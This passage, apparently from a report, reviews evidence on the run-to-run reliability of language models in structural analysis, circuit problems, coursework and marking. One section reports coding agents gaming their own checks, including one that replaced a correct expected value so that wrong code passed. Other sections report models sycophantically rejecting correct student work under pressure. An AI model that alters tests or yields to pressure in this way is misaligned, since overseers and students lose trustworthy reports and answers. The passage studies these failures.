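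Test designers tend to replace tasks that models have mastered with harder ones, which keeps success rates on many tasks near the middle of the range. Average disagreement between runs on new tests can therefore stay the same from year to year even as results on every individual task become more repeatable. An engineer who uses models to calculate the same kinds of beam every year gets more repeatable results, but one who gives each new model harder work may see as much variation as before.

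### When errors become more random

A related dispute is whether more capable models make more repeatable errors. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divide a model's error into bias, which recurs from run to run, and variance, which changes between runs. They call the share due to variance "error-incoherence". In the Qwen3 family, it fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. It rose as models reasoned for longer. They concluded that making models larger is unlikely to remove inconsistent failures.

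Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object that this measure can rise just because a model becomes more accurate. On multiple-choice questions, it is roughly the number of runs that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of wrong runs. If the correct answer for the beam is 45, a model that answers 45 in nine runs out of ten and 30 in the other has one differing run and one wrong run, so it scores 1, the worst possible. A model that answers 30 in nine runs and 45 in one has one differing run and nine wrong runs, so it scores 0.11. Two runs are equally likely to disagree in both cases, but the model that is usually right scores as far less coherent.

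Graham and colleagues recalculated the results for the hardest fifth of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with four ordinary measures of variation, including how often two runs disagree. All four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in each of three open-weight families. Larger models varied less overall, although a larger share of their remaining errors could be one-off slips. For the engineer, the overall variation matters more than that share. The runs also had different worked examples in their prompts, so both analyses include some sensitivity to wording as well as chance.

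### Repeated runs of recent models

Graham and colleagues also put 175 questions to 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5, and asked each model every question 20 times. They chose questions with a clear meaning and either high stakes or an obvious answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions. This is a stricter standard than agreement between two runs, but it doesn't measure correctness. A language model judged whether each set of answers was consistent, and it gave the same verdict only 92% of the time when the researchers shuffled the answers, so some of the apparent contradictions could be judging errors.

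Recent models vary more when the evidence is weak. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed simulated financial data and decided whether returns were predictable. Two runs on the same data reached different conclusions 12% of the time with Opus, 15% with Sol and 20% with Terra. With Qwen3-32B, a much weaker model, the published counts imply about 47%, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin. There were only 40 samples, but the gap between Qwen and the others is large.

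The same model can be much more repeatable on one kind of work than on another. GPT-6.1 Sol's runs disagreed on 5% of the software failures but on 12% of the conversational banking tasks in the previous section, where the model succeeded less than half the time. A company that has measured a model's repeatability in diagnosing software failures would therefore have to measure it again before using the model for banking tasks.

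## How reliable are single runs on engineering problems?

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured success probabilities for beams much like the engineer's in *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*. They gave Llama-3.3 70B Instruct the same beam problem 500 times for each of dozens of load positions and counted the correct answers. The model dates from 2024 and is obsolete, so its success rates are a poor guide to current models. But studies of newer models on engineering problems have used only three to ten runs per task, so this older study is the best evidence on how p changes from one problem to the next.

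### A beam on two supports

All the beams are 10 metres long. Some are simply supported, with a support at each end. The others overhang, with a pin at the left end, a roller in the middle, and the right half unsupported. Each type of beam comes with four kinds of load, which makes eight kinds of problem. The researchers moved the load along the beam one metre at a time, and the model had to give the size and direction of the force at each support.

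This is first-year material. Take the overhanging beam with a load of 10 kilonewtons placed 8 metres from the pin. The turning effects about the pin must balance, so the upward force R at the roller satisfies

5 × R = 8 × 10,

which gives R = 16 kilonewtons. The two support forces must add up to the load, so the force at the pin is 10 − 16 = −6. The minus sign means that the pin pulls the beam down, like the bolts at the back of a diving board. These two equations are enough for every beam in the test, which is what engineers mean when they call a beam statically determinate.

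Liu and colleagues define reliability as the share of correct runs, which is the observed success rate. For the simply supported beams, the averages over all load positions were:

| Load | Correct runs |
|---|---|
| 10 kN at one point | 87.1% |
| 10 kN per metre over one metre | 93.6% |
| Point load plus 10 kN per metre over the whole beam | 75.8% |
| Point load plus 10 kN per metre over one metre | 73.1% |

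Adding a second load only adds a term to each equation, but it lowered the success rate by more than ten points.

Every load position is a separate task with its own p, so these averages hide large differences between positions. The model did well when the load was between the supports, and much worse when it was directly over one of them. A person would find that the easiest case, because the support under the load carries all of it. With 500 runs, the standard error is at most 2.2 percentage points, so chance can't explain the sharp dips.

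On the overhanging beams, success rates fell steeply once the load moved past the roller. With a point load and a full-length load together, they dropped below 10%. Yet the full-length load adds almost no difficulty when solving by hand. It totals 100 kilonewtons and is centered on the roller, so in the worked example it raises the reaction at the roller from 16 to 116 kilonewtons and leaves the reaction at the pin at −6.

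The researchers had tried several wordings of the problem and kept the one that worked best. An engineer who typed the question casually might have gotten worse results.

### Three wrong answers

Liu and colleagues print three of the failed solutions. In one, the load was directly over the roller. The model balanced the vertical forces but not the turning effects, and assumed that the two supports share the load equally. For a 10-kilonewton load, that gives 5 kilonewtons at each support, when the roller should carry all 10. Equal sharing is correct for an evenly loaded floor beam, so the same shortcut would go unnoticed there.

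In another solution, the model wrote both equations correctly but made an algebra error. In the remaining one, it got both magnitudes right but described an upward force as pointing downward.

A calculator would have prevented only the algebra slip. The direction error is hard to spot because all the numbers are right, but it matters because a support that holds a beam down needs different fixings from one that holds it up. *Assessment of ChatGPT for Engineering Statics Analysis* (2025) includes a similar overhanging beam, for which the correct forces are 50 kilonewtons up at one support and 10 kilonewtons down at the other. Its testers explained to ChatGPT-4o, also now obsolete, why the second force is negative, and concluded that the model was not effectively learning from the explanations.

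Models can also fail on problems that need hardly any arithmetic. *An N-Plus-1 GPT Agency for Critical Solution of Mechanical Engineering Analysis Problems* (Patera and Abeyaratne, 2025) uses a problem from an MIT mechanics course. A heavy ball rests on a hinged beam, and a rope runs from the ball over a pulley and down to the beam. The student has to find the force between ball and beam and say whether it equals the ball's weight. The two differ because the taut rope carries part of the weight. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, at high effort, solved the problem flawlessly on one run and got it seriously wrong on the next. Its success probability was about 0.85.

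### Writing code for a solver

Structural engineers rarely solve large problems by hand and instead describe the structure to a program that does the calculation. Liu and colleagues therefore had the same Llama model write a short script for OpenSeesPy, a free library for structural analysis, and built an agent that runs the script automatically. The success rate rose above 99% on all eight kinds of beam, and the dips over the supports and on the overhang disappeared.

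The agent's prompt did much of the work. It assigned the model a role, told it to reason in steps, showed one complete worked example, explained the library's main functions with further examples, and fixed certain blocks of code that the script had to contain. The researchers then removed one part at a time and tested the agent on three new beams, again with 500 runs each:

| Prompt | Overhanging beam, upward loads | Overhanging beam, roller at 7 m | Beam fixed at one end |
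|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 100% | 99.8% | 78.4% |
| Without fixed code blocks | 93.6% | 97.0% | 55.6% |
| Without function examples | 2.6% | 29.6% | 62.3% |
| Without the complete example | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even with access to a solver, the model failed in all 1,500 runs without the complete example. It left out parts of the script or put them in the wrong order. The earlier figure of 99% may slightly overstate the method's reliability, because the function examples show how to place a point load inside a distributed load, the same combination used in the original test.

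The few remaining errors were mistakes in describing the beam. The agent sometimes extended a distributed load from one metre to two, which doubles the total load. In a simply supported beam, this mistake errs on the safe side.

The other mistake is more dangerous. The agent occasionally added a roller under the free end of an overhanging beam, probably because beams with supported ends are more common. In the worked example, the largest bending moment is 10 × 3 = 30 kilonewton-metres, at the middle roller. Adding a roller at the free end reduces the calculated maximum to 10.3. The solver's calculation is correct but for the wrong beam, and an engineer who trusted the result would choose a beam with about a third of the strength it needs.

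### From beams to building frames

Some of the same researchers later tested a system on whole building frames in *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (Geng, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). They ran it ten times on each of ten irregular frames of up to seven storeys, and counted a run as correct only if every monitored result was within 1% of the value from a model they had built by hand. The system splits the job between several agents, which lay out each floor, connect the floors with columns, add supports and loads, and write a script for the commercial program SAP2000. Checks between these steps catch problems such as duplicate joints.

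On average, 90% of runs were correct, and every frame had a success rate of at least 80%. In the failed runs, the agents gave columns the properties of beams, left out loads or added loads that nobody had specified. The same sorts of mistake occurred in the beam study, but there are many more opportunities to make them in a frame. If a job takes ten independent steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of the time.

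Geng and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the complete SAP2000 script in one go, and neither produced a correct frame. They conclude that leading general-purpose models are insufficient for this kind of work. But the comparison was uneven, because the multi-agent system had a template of SAP2000 commands in its instructions, while the two general models got only the description of the building. SAP2000 could import 4% of GPT-5.4's scripts and 47% of Gemini's, often because a table name was slightly wrong. A large part of the 0% therefore reflects unfamiliarity with a file format, much like Llama's 0% without the complete example. The geometry also changed from run to run. In one run, GPT-5.4 stretched an open atrium across the full width of the building. In another, it got part of the atrium right but left out floor slabs in some bays.

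### Finite element code with recent models

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, tested models much closer to the current frontier. Their 17 tasks concern the finite element method, which divides an object into small pieces and calculates how they deform together. The tasks include modeling plates that bend, metal that stays deformed after the load is gone, and structures that vibrate. For each task, the model must write a Python function from a detailed specification. A run succeeds if the function's results match those of a reference program on every test input.

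Fifteen models attempted each task five times, without being able to run their code. The table shows seven of the models. The last column is calculated from the published scores. With three runs per task, the rerun disagreement is two-thirds of the gap between pass@3 and pass^3.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 93.5% | 79.4% | 9% |
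| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 93.5% | 68.8% | 16% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 95.9% | 71.2% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 80.0% | 87.6% | 71.8% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 65.9% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 70.6% | 38.8% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 49.4% | 14.1% | 24% |

On engineering problems, models with higher average scores generally give more repeatable results, but there are exceptions. GPT-6 Astra has a higher average score than Gemini 3.1 Pro but a lower chance of solving a task three times in a row.

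Difficulty varied widely between tasks. Fourteen of the fifteen models built a triangular mesh of a circle correctly on all five runs, but the models got the formulas for the Specht triangle, a kind of plate element, right in only 4 of 75 runs. Even the mesh results don't establish that any one model is highly reliable, because five successes in five runs show only that p is above about 55%.

Hamdi and colleagues also tested six of the models as agents that could run and revise their code, using their own minimal harness, SimpleAgent, and a general one, OpenHands. With SimpleAgent, Claude Opus 5's pass@3 rose from 90.6% to 96.5% and its pass^3 from 65.9% to 77.1%. DeepSeek V4 Flash's pass^3 rose the most, from 14.1% to 53.5%. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass@3 rose by ten points while its pass^3 stayed at about 38%, so running its code made Luna more likely to solve a problem at least once in three runs,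 but not more likely to solve it in all three.

Results got worse on some tasks. Kimi K3 solved one fracture problem on all five runs without tools, but in OpenHands it used up its token budget on all five runs without submitting anything. Across all combinations of model and task, SimpleAgent raised the number of successes in 41 cases and lowered it in 12, while OpenHands raised it in 31 and lowered it in 18. Many of these changes are probably due to chance, since two sets of five runs on a task with a 70% chance of success give different counts 73% of the time. SimpleAgent's gains are too lopsided to be chance alone, but the evidence that OpenHands helps is weaker.

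### Passing their own tests

The agents were supposed to test their code before submitting it, but in 249 runs they submitted wrong code. In 73% of these runs, the tests left out situations that mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested a program for vibrating solids only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. In 29%, the tests contained the same mistake as the code. In 12%, the agent adjusted the test or explained away the result. Kimi K3 once replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its own wrong output.

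Language models assigned these categories, and one run could fall into several. Three models agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 runs, and a fourth settled the rest, so the percentages are rough. The examples are still a good reason not to rely on an agent's report that its own code passed all tests.

Hamdi and colleagues then gave the testing to a separate agent, which could not read the code and had to approve it before submission. With GPT-6 Astra writing the code and Claude Fable 5.1 testing it, pass^3 reached 88.8%, the highest in the study. The two models had scored 68.8% and 79.4% when working alone without tools. The experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from the separate tester, because the researchers did not test either model as a single agent that could run its own code.

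### From a request to a finished analysis

In *StructureClaw*, Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested the whole path from a client's request to the analysis and, where required, a report. They wrote 150 scenarios. Fifty are complete plain-text requests, for example for a steel frame or a truss. Another fifty contain missing, contradictory or invalid information, and the right response may be to ask a question or refuse to run the analysis. The remaining fifty start from an image or a drawing file.

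A run succeeds only if every required item is right. On an ordinary request, the agent's description of the structure has to match a reference in every joint, member, support and load, and the calculated forces and movements have to be within about 1% of the reference results. Each model ran each scenario three times. Qin and colleagues call three successes "stable success", one or two successes "unstable" and none "stable failure". They leave out pass@3 because it would reward retrying and they are interested in a single attempt.

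The first two rows below cover the same requests in two modes. In one, the agent could choose from specialised guidance, such as instructions for steel frames, while in the other it had only general guidance. The last column is again calculated.

| Scenarios | Average success | Stable success | Unstable | Stable failure | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete requests, specialised guidance | 82.9% | 67.3% | 26.9% | 5.8% | 18% |
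| Complete requests, general guidance | 22.0% | 14.0% | 15.3% | 70.7% | 10% |
| Missing or conflicting information | 82.6% | 72.4% | 19.1% | 8.4% | 13% |
| Images and drawings | 53.2% | 32.7% | 37.7% | 29.7% | 25% |

The success rates are averages over nine models, or six for images and drawings. Many scenarios were unstable even though all the agent models ran at temperature 0. The overall score again hid this variation, differing by less than one percentage point across the three rounds. Agents with only general guidance gave the most repeatable results, mainly because they failed every time.

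Individual models differed widely. On complete requests with specialised guidance, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 97.3% of runs and was stable on 92% of scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a slightly higher average success rate than Claude Opus 4.8 (88.7% against 86.7%) but was stable on fewer scenarios (70% against 78%). Kimi-K2.6 ranked second when information was missing or conflicting, with 88.7%, but last on images and drawings, with 13.3% and no stable successes. An office that had tested it only on written requests would not have discovered this weakness.

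The strict matching probably makes some of these rates too low. Competent engineers can divide the same frame into members differently, and an agent that chose a valid division that differed from the reference would fail. Other features of the test may make the rates too high. The same team wrote both the specialised guidance and the scenarios, although it checked that the agent's code contained no distinctive phrases from the test. GLM-5.2 judged the written responses, so it partly graded itself in the scenarios with missing information, where it ranked first.

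### The same model with a different p

Small changes to a problem or to the help available can move p across almost its whole range. Moving a load past a roller reduced Llama's success rate from good to very poor, and specialised guidance raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 4% to 88.7% on the same requests. *FEM-Bench* (2025), the predecessor of the finite element study, includes a task to write a function that assembles a matrix engineers use to predict when a frame will buckle. The function was the same in every test, but the prompt supplied all, some or none of the helper functions. With all of them, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 each succeeded on five runs out of five. With some, they succeeded on four, five and three respectively. With none, all three models failed every time.

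A model's success rate on one kind of problem is therefore a poor guide to its success rate on another, even when the problems look similar. An engineer who tested a model on twenty beams with loads between the supports would learn very little about how reliably it solves problems with overhanging beams.

Tools change the kind of failure as well as its frequency. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) argues that its numerical results are trustworthy and reproducible because validated solver code, not the language model, produces them. That is true once the model has described the problem, but the description can still vary from run to run, and most failures now occur there. With specialised guidance, 231 of the runs on complete requests in StructureClaw failed. The first error was a mismatch between the described structure and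 the reference in 127 of them, failure to produce an adequate description in 85, and wrong numerical results from a correct description in only eight.

Planning and optimisation problems show a similar pattern. In *ORAgentBench*, the best of fourteen combinations of model and harness passed 35.5% of tasks, mostly in one run each. Across all fourteen, 54.8% of failures occurred because the agent formulated the problem incorrectly, for example by missing an operating rule.

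### How much of engineering the tests cover

All of this evidence comes from a narrow part of engineering, mostly the analysis of solid structures, and the tests are small. *MarkovSim* (2026), which presents an agent for engineering simulations, uses six problems with three runs each.

The tests also cover only part of an engineer's work. Liu and colleagues told the model where the supports were and how heavy the loads were. In a real building, the engineer has to decide what the floor may have to carry, whether a support really lets the beam rotate, and which rules of the building code apply. Then someone has to choose the beam, design its connections and make sure it can be built. Geng and colleagues used the same materials and the same pattern of loads for all ten frames, and their system can't yet handle curved plans, earthquakes or bracing. Qin and colleagues say that their results don't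 establish suitability for construction, full compliance with building codes or equivalence to professional review.

None of these studies has repeated the 500-run test on simple beam problems with a current model. The best models of late 2026 would probably solve nearly all of them, since they can write much harder finite element programs. But they could still fail once in a hundred runs or once in ten thousand, and three or five runs are too few to distinguish these rates. An engineering office could cheaply check its own beams with a few hundred runs of each. Llama's results suggest starting with beams that have a load directly over a support or on an overhang.

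## How reliable are single runs on coursework, tutoring and marking?

Suppose a teacher sets the floor beam problem as homework, and each of 30 students asks a chatbot for the largest bending moment. If p = 0.9, about three of them will get a wrong answer, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. Even with a much better model, there is a fair chance that at least one student will get a wrong answer.

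| Success probability p | Expected wrong answers among 30 students | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3 | 96% |
| 0.97 | 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 0.999 | 0.03 | 3% |

Students who ask exactly the same question can also get different answers. At p = 0.9, one of two classmates will be right and the other wrong 18% of the time. Comparing answers can alert them to an error, but only if the model's errors vary from run to run.

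On some questions, repeated runs of a model give different answers. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) put 46 multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.1, 100 times each. The questions come from two standard tests of basic physics concepts.

| | Mechanics | Electricity and magnetism |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 20 | 26 |
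| Average success rate | 76% | 57% |
| Right in all 100 runs | 11 | 11 |
| Right in some runs | 6 | 13 |
| Right in no run | 3 | 2 |

On most of the mechanics questions, either nearly everyone in a class of 30 would get the right answer or everyone would get a wrong one, although the 76% average suggests about seven wrong answers per question. On two of these questions, all 100 runs gave the same wrong option, so classmates who compared answers would have agreed and missed the error. The runs were substantially split on only three mechanics questions, with an average success rate of 44%.

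GPT-5.1 is no longer a current model. In the test, it received each question as a screenshot and had to reply with a single letter, without showing any working. Its success rates may therefore be lower than those a student would get in an ordinary conversation.

### Circuit problems

Many coursework problems include a diagram, and a model that misreads it will usually get the problem wrong. *CIRCUIT* (Skelic, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 510 electrical circuit problems adapted from university courses and textbooks. The best model, the now-obsolete GPT-4o, got 48% right.

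The 510 problems consist of 102 distinct problems, each with five sets of numbers. GPT-4o solved all five versions of 27% of the 102 problems. If it had had a 48% chance of solving each version of every problem, that share would have been only 2.5%, so it must have been far better at some circuits than at others. These results don't measure p, because the numbers changed between attempts and success therefore depended on both robustness to those changes and chance.

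*CircuChain* (2026) tested newer models on 100 smaller tasks that use Kirchhoff's laws, the rules for the voltages around a loop and the currents at a junction. GPT-5 got 66% right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 65%, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. With only 100 tasks, the 95% intervals for the top two models run from about 55% to 74%, so the test can't show which of them is better.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model-Based Systems for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving*, built a system around Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve on such results. On its own, the model solved 66 of 83 problems (80%) from an undergraduate course. In 13 of the 17 failures, it got the polarity of a source, the direction of a current or the connections between components wrong.

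The system addresses these errors in two stages. In the first, image-recognition software crops each voltage or current source out of the diagram. Gemini identifies the polarity from the cropped image, which it does much more reliably than from the whole diagram, and the system corrects the description of the circuit. In the second stage, Gemini solves the problem and separately writes an input file for ngspice, a circuit simulator. If Gemini's answer matches the simulator's, the system accepts the solution. If not, it tries again, and it can refer a persistent mismatch to a person.

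The full system solved 81 of the 83 problems, or 98%. On 43 problems from a different textbook, it raised the success rate from 58% to 84%. The lower final score suggests that the first result was partly specific to the problems on which the researchers developed the system. The simulator also can't catch every mistake. In one of the 83 problems, both calculations relied on the same misreading of the diagram and gave the same wrong answer.

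(Chen and colleagues describe GPT-4o's earlier 48% as the share of circuits with at least three of five versions right. It is the plain share of correct answers, although the other figure happens to be almost the same, at 47%.)

### Trusses, and students who doubt correct work

Current models do considerably better on trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that hold up many roofs and bridges. A typical exercise is to find the force in a bar and whether the load stretches or squeezes it. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 200 such problems, about half from textbooks and the rest newly written. Success rates ranged from 64.5% to 97.0%.

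Each model attempted each problem only once, so these averages can't show whether GPT-6 Astra would fail on the same six trusses every time. Apostolakis and colleagues say they didn't repeat the study because running it once cost about $2,000 in fees.

They also tested something that matters more to a tutor than to an engineer. A simulated student presented a completely correct solution and insisted that it was wrong, because friends, the professor and the textbook's answer key all had a different result. The model had to say whether the work was correct. These are the results for seven of the models:

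| Model | Problems solved | Correct work confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5% | 76.0% |

How well a model solved problems was a poor predictor of how it handled the doubting student. GPT-5.6 Sol solved almost as many problems as GPT-6 Astra but rejected correct work about six times as often.

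Some of these rejections could occur because the model can't solve the problem, so Apostolakis and colleagues also did the count using only problems that each model had solved earlier. The models still rejected between 1.6% and 50.0% of the correct solutions. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. That is plausible, but they didn't test the same correct solutions with a neutrally worded prompt, so some models may simply be too critical. Some of the rejections may also be due to run-to-run variation.

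When the student's work did contain a mistake, every model found it in at least 90% of cases. The task was easy because the steps were typed and numbered, and the one error came near the beginning. Photographs of handwritten homework would be harder to check.

### ChatGPT on three programming assignments

The most consistent coursework results come from *ChatGPT Solves All Tested Qiskit Homework Assignments* (Kaltchenko and Tiwana, 2026). To stop students from using ChatGPT to do their homework, Kaltchenko and Tiwana designed three assignments in Qiskit, a software library for programming quantum computers. Each student would get different starting values, run a program, submit the results in a fixed format and write short reflections. The researchers gave ChatGPT one fixed version of each assignment in 50 separate sessions. All 150 sessions ended with a program that ran and passed the automatic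 grader.

With 50 successes in 50 attempts on each assignment, the success probability for each is above 94.2%, at 95% confidence. The average across the three assignments, based on all 150 successes, has a higher lower bound of 98.0%. If the success probability were 94.2%, one or two students in a class of 30 would still fail.

The figure describes a short session rather than strictly a single run, because a person could send up to two follow-up messages to paste in an error message or ask for a missing file. In eight of the nine sessions that Kaltchenko and Tiwana recorded in full, the program stopped the first time because the computer lacked an optional drawing package. The quantum calculations needed no correction. A student could easily send such a follow-up message, but software that ran the first reply unattended would have failed in those eight sessions.

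The result also covers only these three versions of the assignments. Different starting values probably wouldn't change it much, since the assignments spelled out how to calculate the answers from them, but a more open-ended project might. The grader mainly compared the submitted results with the expected ones and didn't fully check the circuits, so a flawed program could in principle have passed.

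### Does the same work get the same mark?

Schools and universities can also use models to mark work. A run is then one marking of one piece of work, and it matters to students whether a second marking would give the same result.

In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash mark each of 435 handwritten geometry papers from a Belgian engineering entrance exam four times. For every question, the model received an image of the answer and a list of criteria, and decided whether the answer met each one. Ordinary software then added up the points.

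Only 49% of the papers got the same total all four times. Most differences were small, and two markings of the same paper differed by an average of 0.6 points out of 40. But 23 students (5.3%) passed in some markings and failed in others. Their marks averaged 19.9, just below the pass mark of 20.

The individual decisions were much more consistent than the totals. All four markings agreed on 97.07% of the decisions, but each paper required 28 of them. If the decisions varied independently, the chance of agreement on all 28 would be 0.9707²⁸, or 43%, which is close to the observed rate.

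Studies of marking often report the intraclass correlation, which makes marking look much more reliable. It is the share of the variance in marks that comes from real differences between pieces of work rather than differences between repeated markings. For the geometry exam it was 0.991. The students' marks had a standard deviation of 8.5 points, compared with about 0.8 for the chance variation in a single marking, so chance accounted for less than 1% of the variance. A high value is good evidence that repeated markings will put the class in nearly the same order, but not that an individual student will get the same mark twice.

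The gap between correlation and exact agreement is even wider in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), in which three models each scored 996 short answers three times. The GPT model's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.935, but two of its scores for the same answer were identical only 36% of the time. The DeepSeek model's scores were identical 72% of the time.

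Some studies report the correlation for the average of many markings, which is higher still. *CodEv* (2025) repeated each grading 20 times and reported values above 0.97 for every model. The value for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that is now obsolete, was 0.971. The standard formula for converting this to a single marking gives 0.971 / (20 − 19 × 0.971), or about 0.63, which is the reliability a teacher would get by marking each assignment once with that model.

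Longer and more open-ended work seems to vary more. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), each grader scored the same final project three times. The three scores were identical for only 12% of projects and differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. This is awkward for students who use a model's mark to judge whether a revision has improved their work. In the last round of revision, 51% of the changes in score were no larger than the grader's own variation. (Models had written these projects too, so results for student work may differ.)

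### Repeatable marks can still be wrong

Marks can be almost perfectly repeatable and still be unfair. For *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) collected 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. Three models marked 165 of them five times each at temperature 0. Depending on the model, 86.7% to 99.4% of these assignments stayed in the same degree class in all five runs.

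Agreement with the universities' own markers was much weaker. The correlation between an individual model's ranking of assignments and the human markers' ranking ranged from 0.34 to 0.67, depending on the university and the model. The models also gave too many marks near the middle of the scale. When human markers put two assignments 10 points apart, the models put them only 2.5 to 3 points apart on average. The models marked first-class work about 12 points lower than the human markers did, and raised work that the humans had marked below 50 by about as much.

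This bunching probably helps explain why the degree classes were so stable. It also limits what a second model's marks can add, because all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments.

Repeating the marking won't fix such errors. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that averaging several scores from one model made the result more stable but no more accurate. It also found that upgrading to a newer version in the same family could shift scores by up to 13% of the scale. Two equally good essays handed in a week apart could get different marks if the model was upgraded in between.

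The order of marking can also matter. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that rankings of software engineering coursework became less consistent when the model could see its earlier grading. Starting a new conversation for each student avoids this.

Human marking is a less reliable benchmark than these comparisons might suggest. Corsi and colleagues cite an older study of psychology degrees in Britain, in which the correlation between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory courses. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025) found that people's marks varied more than those from repeated runs of the same model, even when one person marked the same work in two sessions.

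Schaus and Ronval also looked at papers on which Gemini and the human markers strongly disagreed, and several times the human mark was the wrong one. Some markers had clicked "100% correct answer" for a blank page when they meant to click the option next to it. Students usually reported errors that lowered their marks but had no reason to report errors that raised them.

So a model may well mark more consistently than a person. Whether its marks are better depends on the subject, and in the evidence so far, models mark mathematics with detailed criteria better than essays. On the geometry exam, Gemini's marks had a correlation of 0.97 with the human marks. Even there, a single run is a poor basis for failing a student by half a point.

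### Can students tell when an answer is wrong?

An unreliable tutor would do less harm if students could recognise its mistakes. Apostolakis and colleagues cite a Boston University survey in which 84% of students at the end of a statics course agreed that they could judge whether an AI-generated solution to a mechanics problem was correct.

Deutsch and Oca tested this ability by showing 38 engineering students four solutions by GPT-5.1, two correct and two wrong, and asking them to accept or reject each one. The students accepted only 7.9% of the wrong solutions but rejected 21.1% of the correct ones.

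Deutsch and Oca's figures show that students caught most of the errors, and that their main problem was being too suspicious. Deutsch and Oca nevertheless conclude that students don't reliably detect wrong solutions, and at one point describe them as worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones, which is the opposite of what the figures show.

When most answers are right, that suspicion leads students to reject many correct ones. Suppose a class with these rates sees 100 solutions, 90 of them correct. The students would reject about nine of the ten wrong solutions but also 19 correct ones, so two-thirds of the solutions they rejected would be correct. Of the roughly 72 they accepted, fewer than one would be wrong.

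Students doing real homework would probably be worse at spotting errors. The participants knew they were supposed to look for errors, had studied or were studying the subject, and saw only short questions about basic concepts. A student who wants to finish an assignment is less likely to be looking for mistakes. Participants who used AI more often also did worse at judging the solutions, but this is weak evidence because there were only 38 students, who judged four solutions each. Weaker students may also use AI more.

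Beginners have trouble spotting errors because they ask for help with things they don't yet understand. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined feedback on statistics exams and distinguished errors that students can easily see from those they can't. One answer about a table of dog and cat owners mentioned birds and fish, which would confuse a student but is unlikely to mislead one. A fluent explanation of when to use a statistical measure can be wrong or incomplete with no such obvious sign.

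*Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) describes a course assistant whose web page warned students that its answers might contain incorrect information. Such warnings may not help much, according to the study, because students may lack the time or ability to check every answer.

### Effects on learning

A wrong answer in homework does more lasting damage if the student learns something false from it. In an experiment reported in *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, 2025), beginners worked on a complex problem with one of two chatbots. One tended to confirm their misconceptions and the other corrected them. People did better with the one that corrected them, while the agreeable one reinforced their mistakes and led them to rely on unhelpful advice. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% didn't notice the difference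 in behaviour.

The researchers made that chatbot sycophantic on purpose, so the experiment doesn't establish how often an ordinary one would mislead people. But it shows that users' satisfaction is a poor measure of a tutor's reliability, and it makes the results on trusses more worrying, since a student who doubts correct work can end up with a new misconception.

The best-known trial in schools is harder to interpret. Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly a thousand high school students to different kinds of help with mathematics. According to a summary by Apostolakis and colleagues, unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved the students' practice work but lowered their scores by 17% on a later exam taken without it. A tutoring version largely removed this harm.

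Incorrect answers may not explain the whole 17%, because students can also learn less when a chatbot does their work for them, even if every answer is right. The tutoring version gave hints instead of answers and also had verified solutions to work from. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from fewer errors and how much from making students think.

There is good evidence that guided use can help. Apostolakis and colleagues also describe an introductory physics course in which an AI tutor, again with verified solutions, roughly doubled learning gains. In an online experiment, *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) tested a tutor that responded to mistakes with questions leading the learner towards the answer. Learners resolved 64% of their errors with its help. But adding an explanation of the individual learner's error to a prewritten explanation brought no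 detectable benefit.

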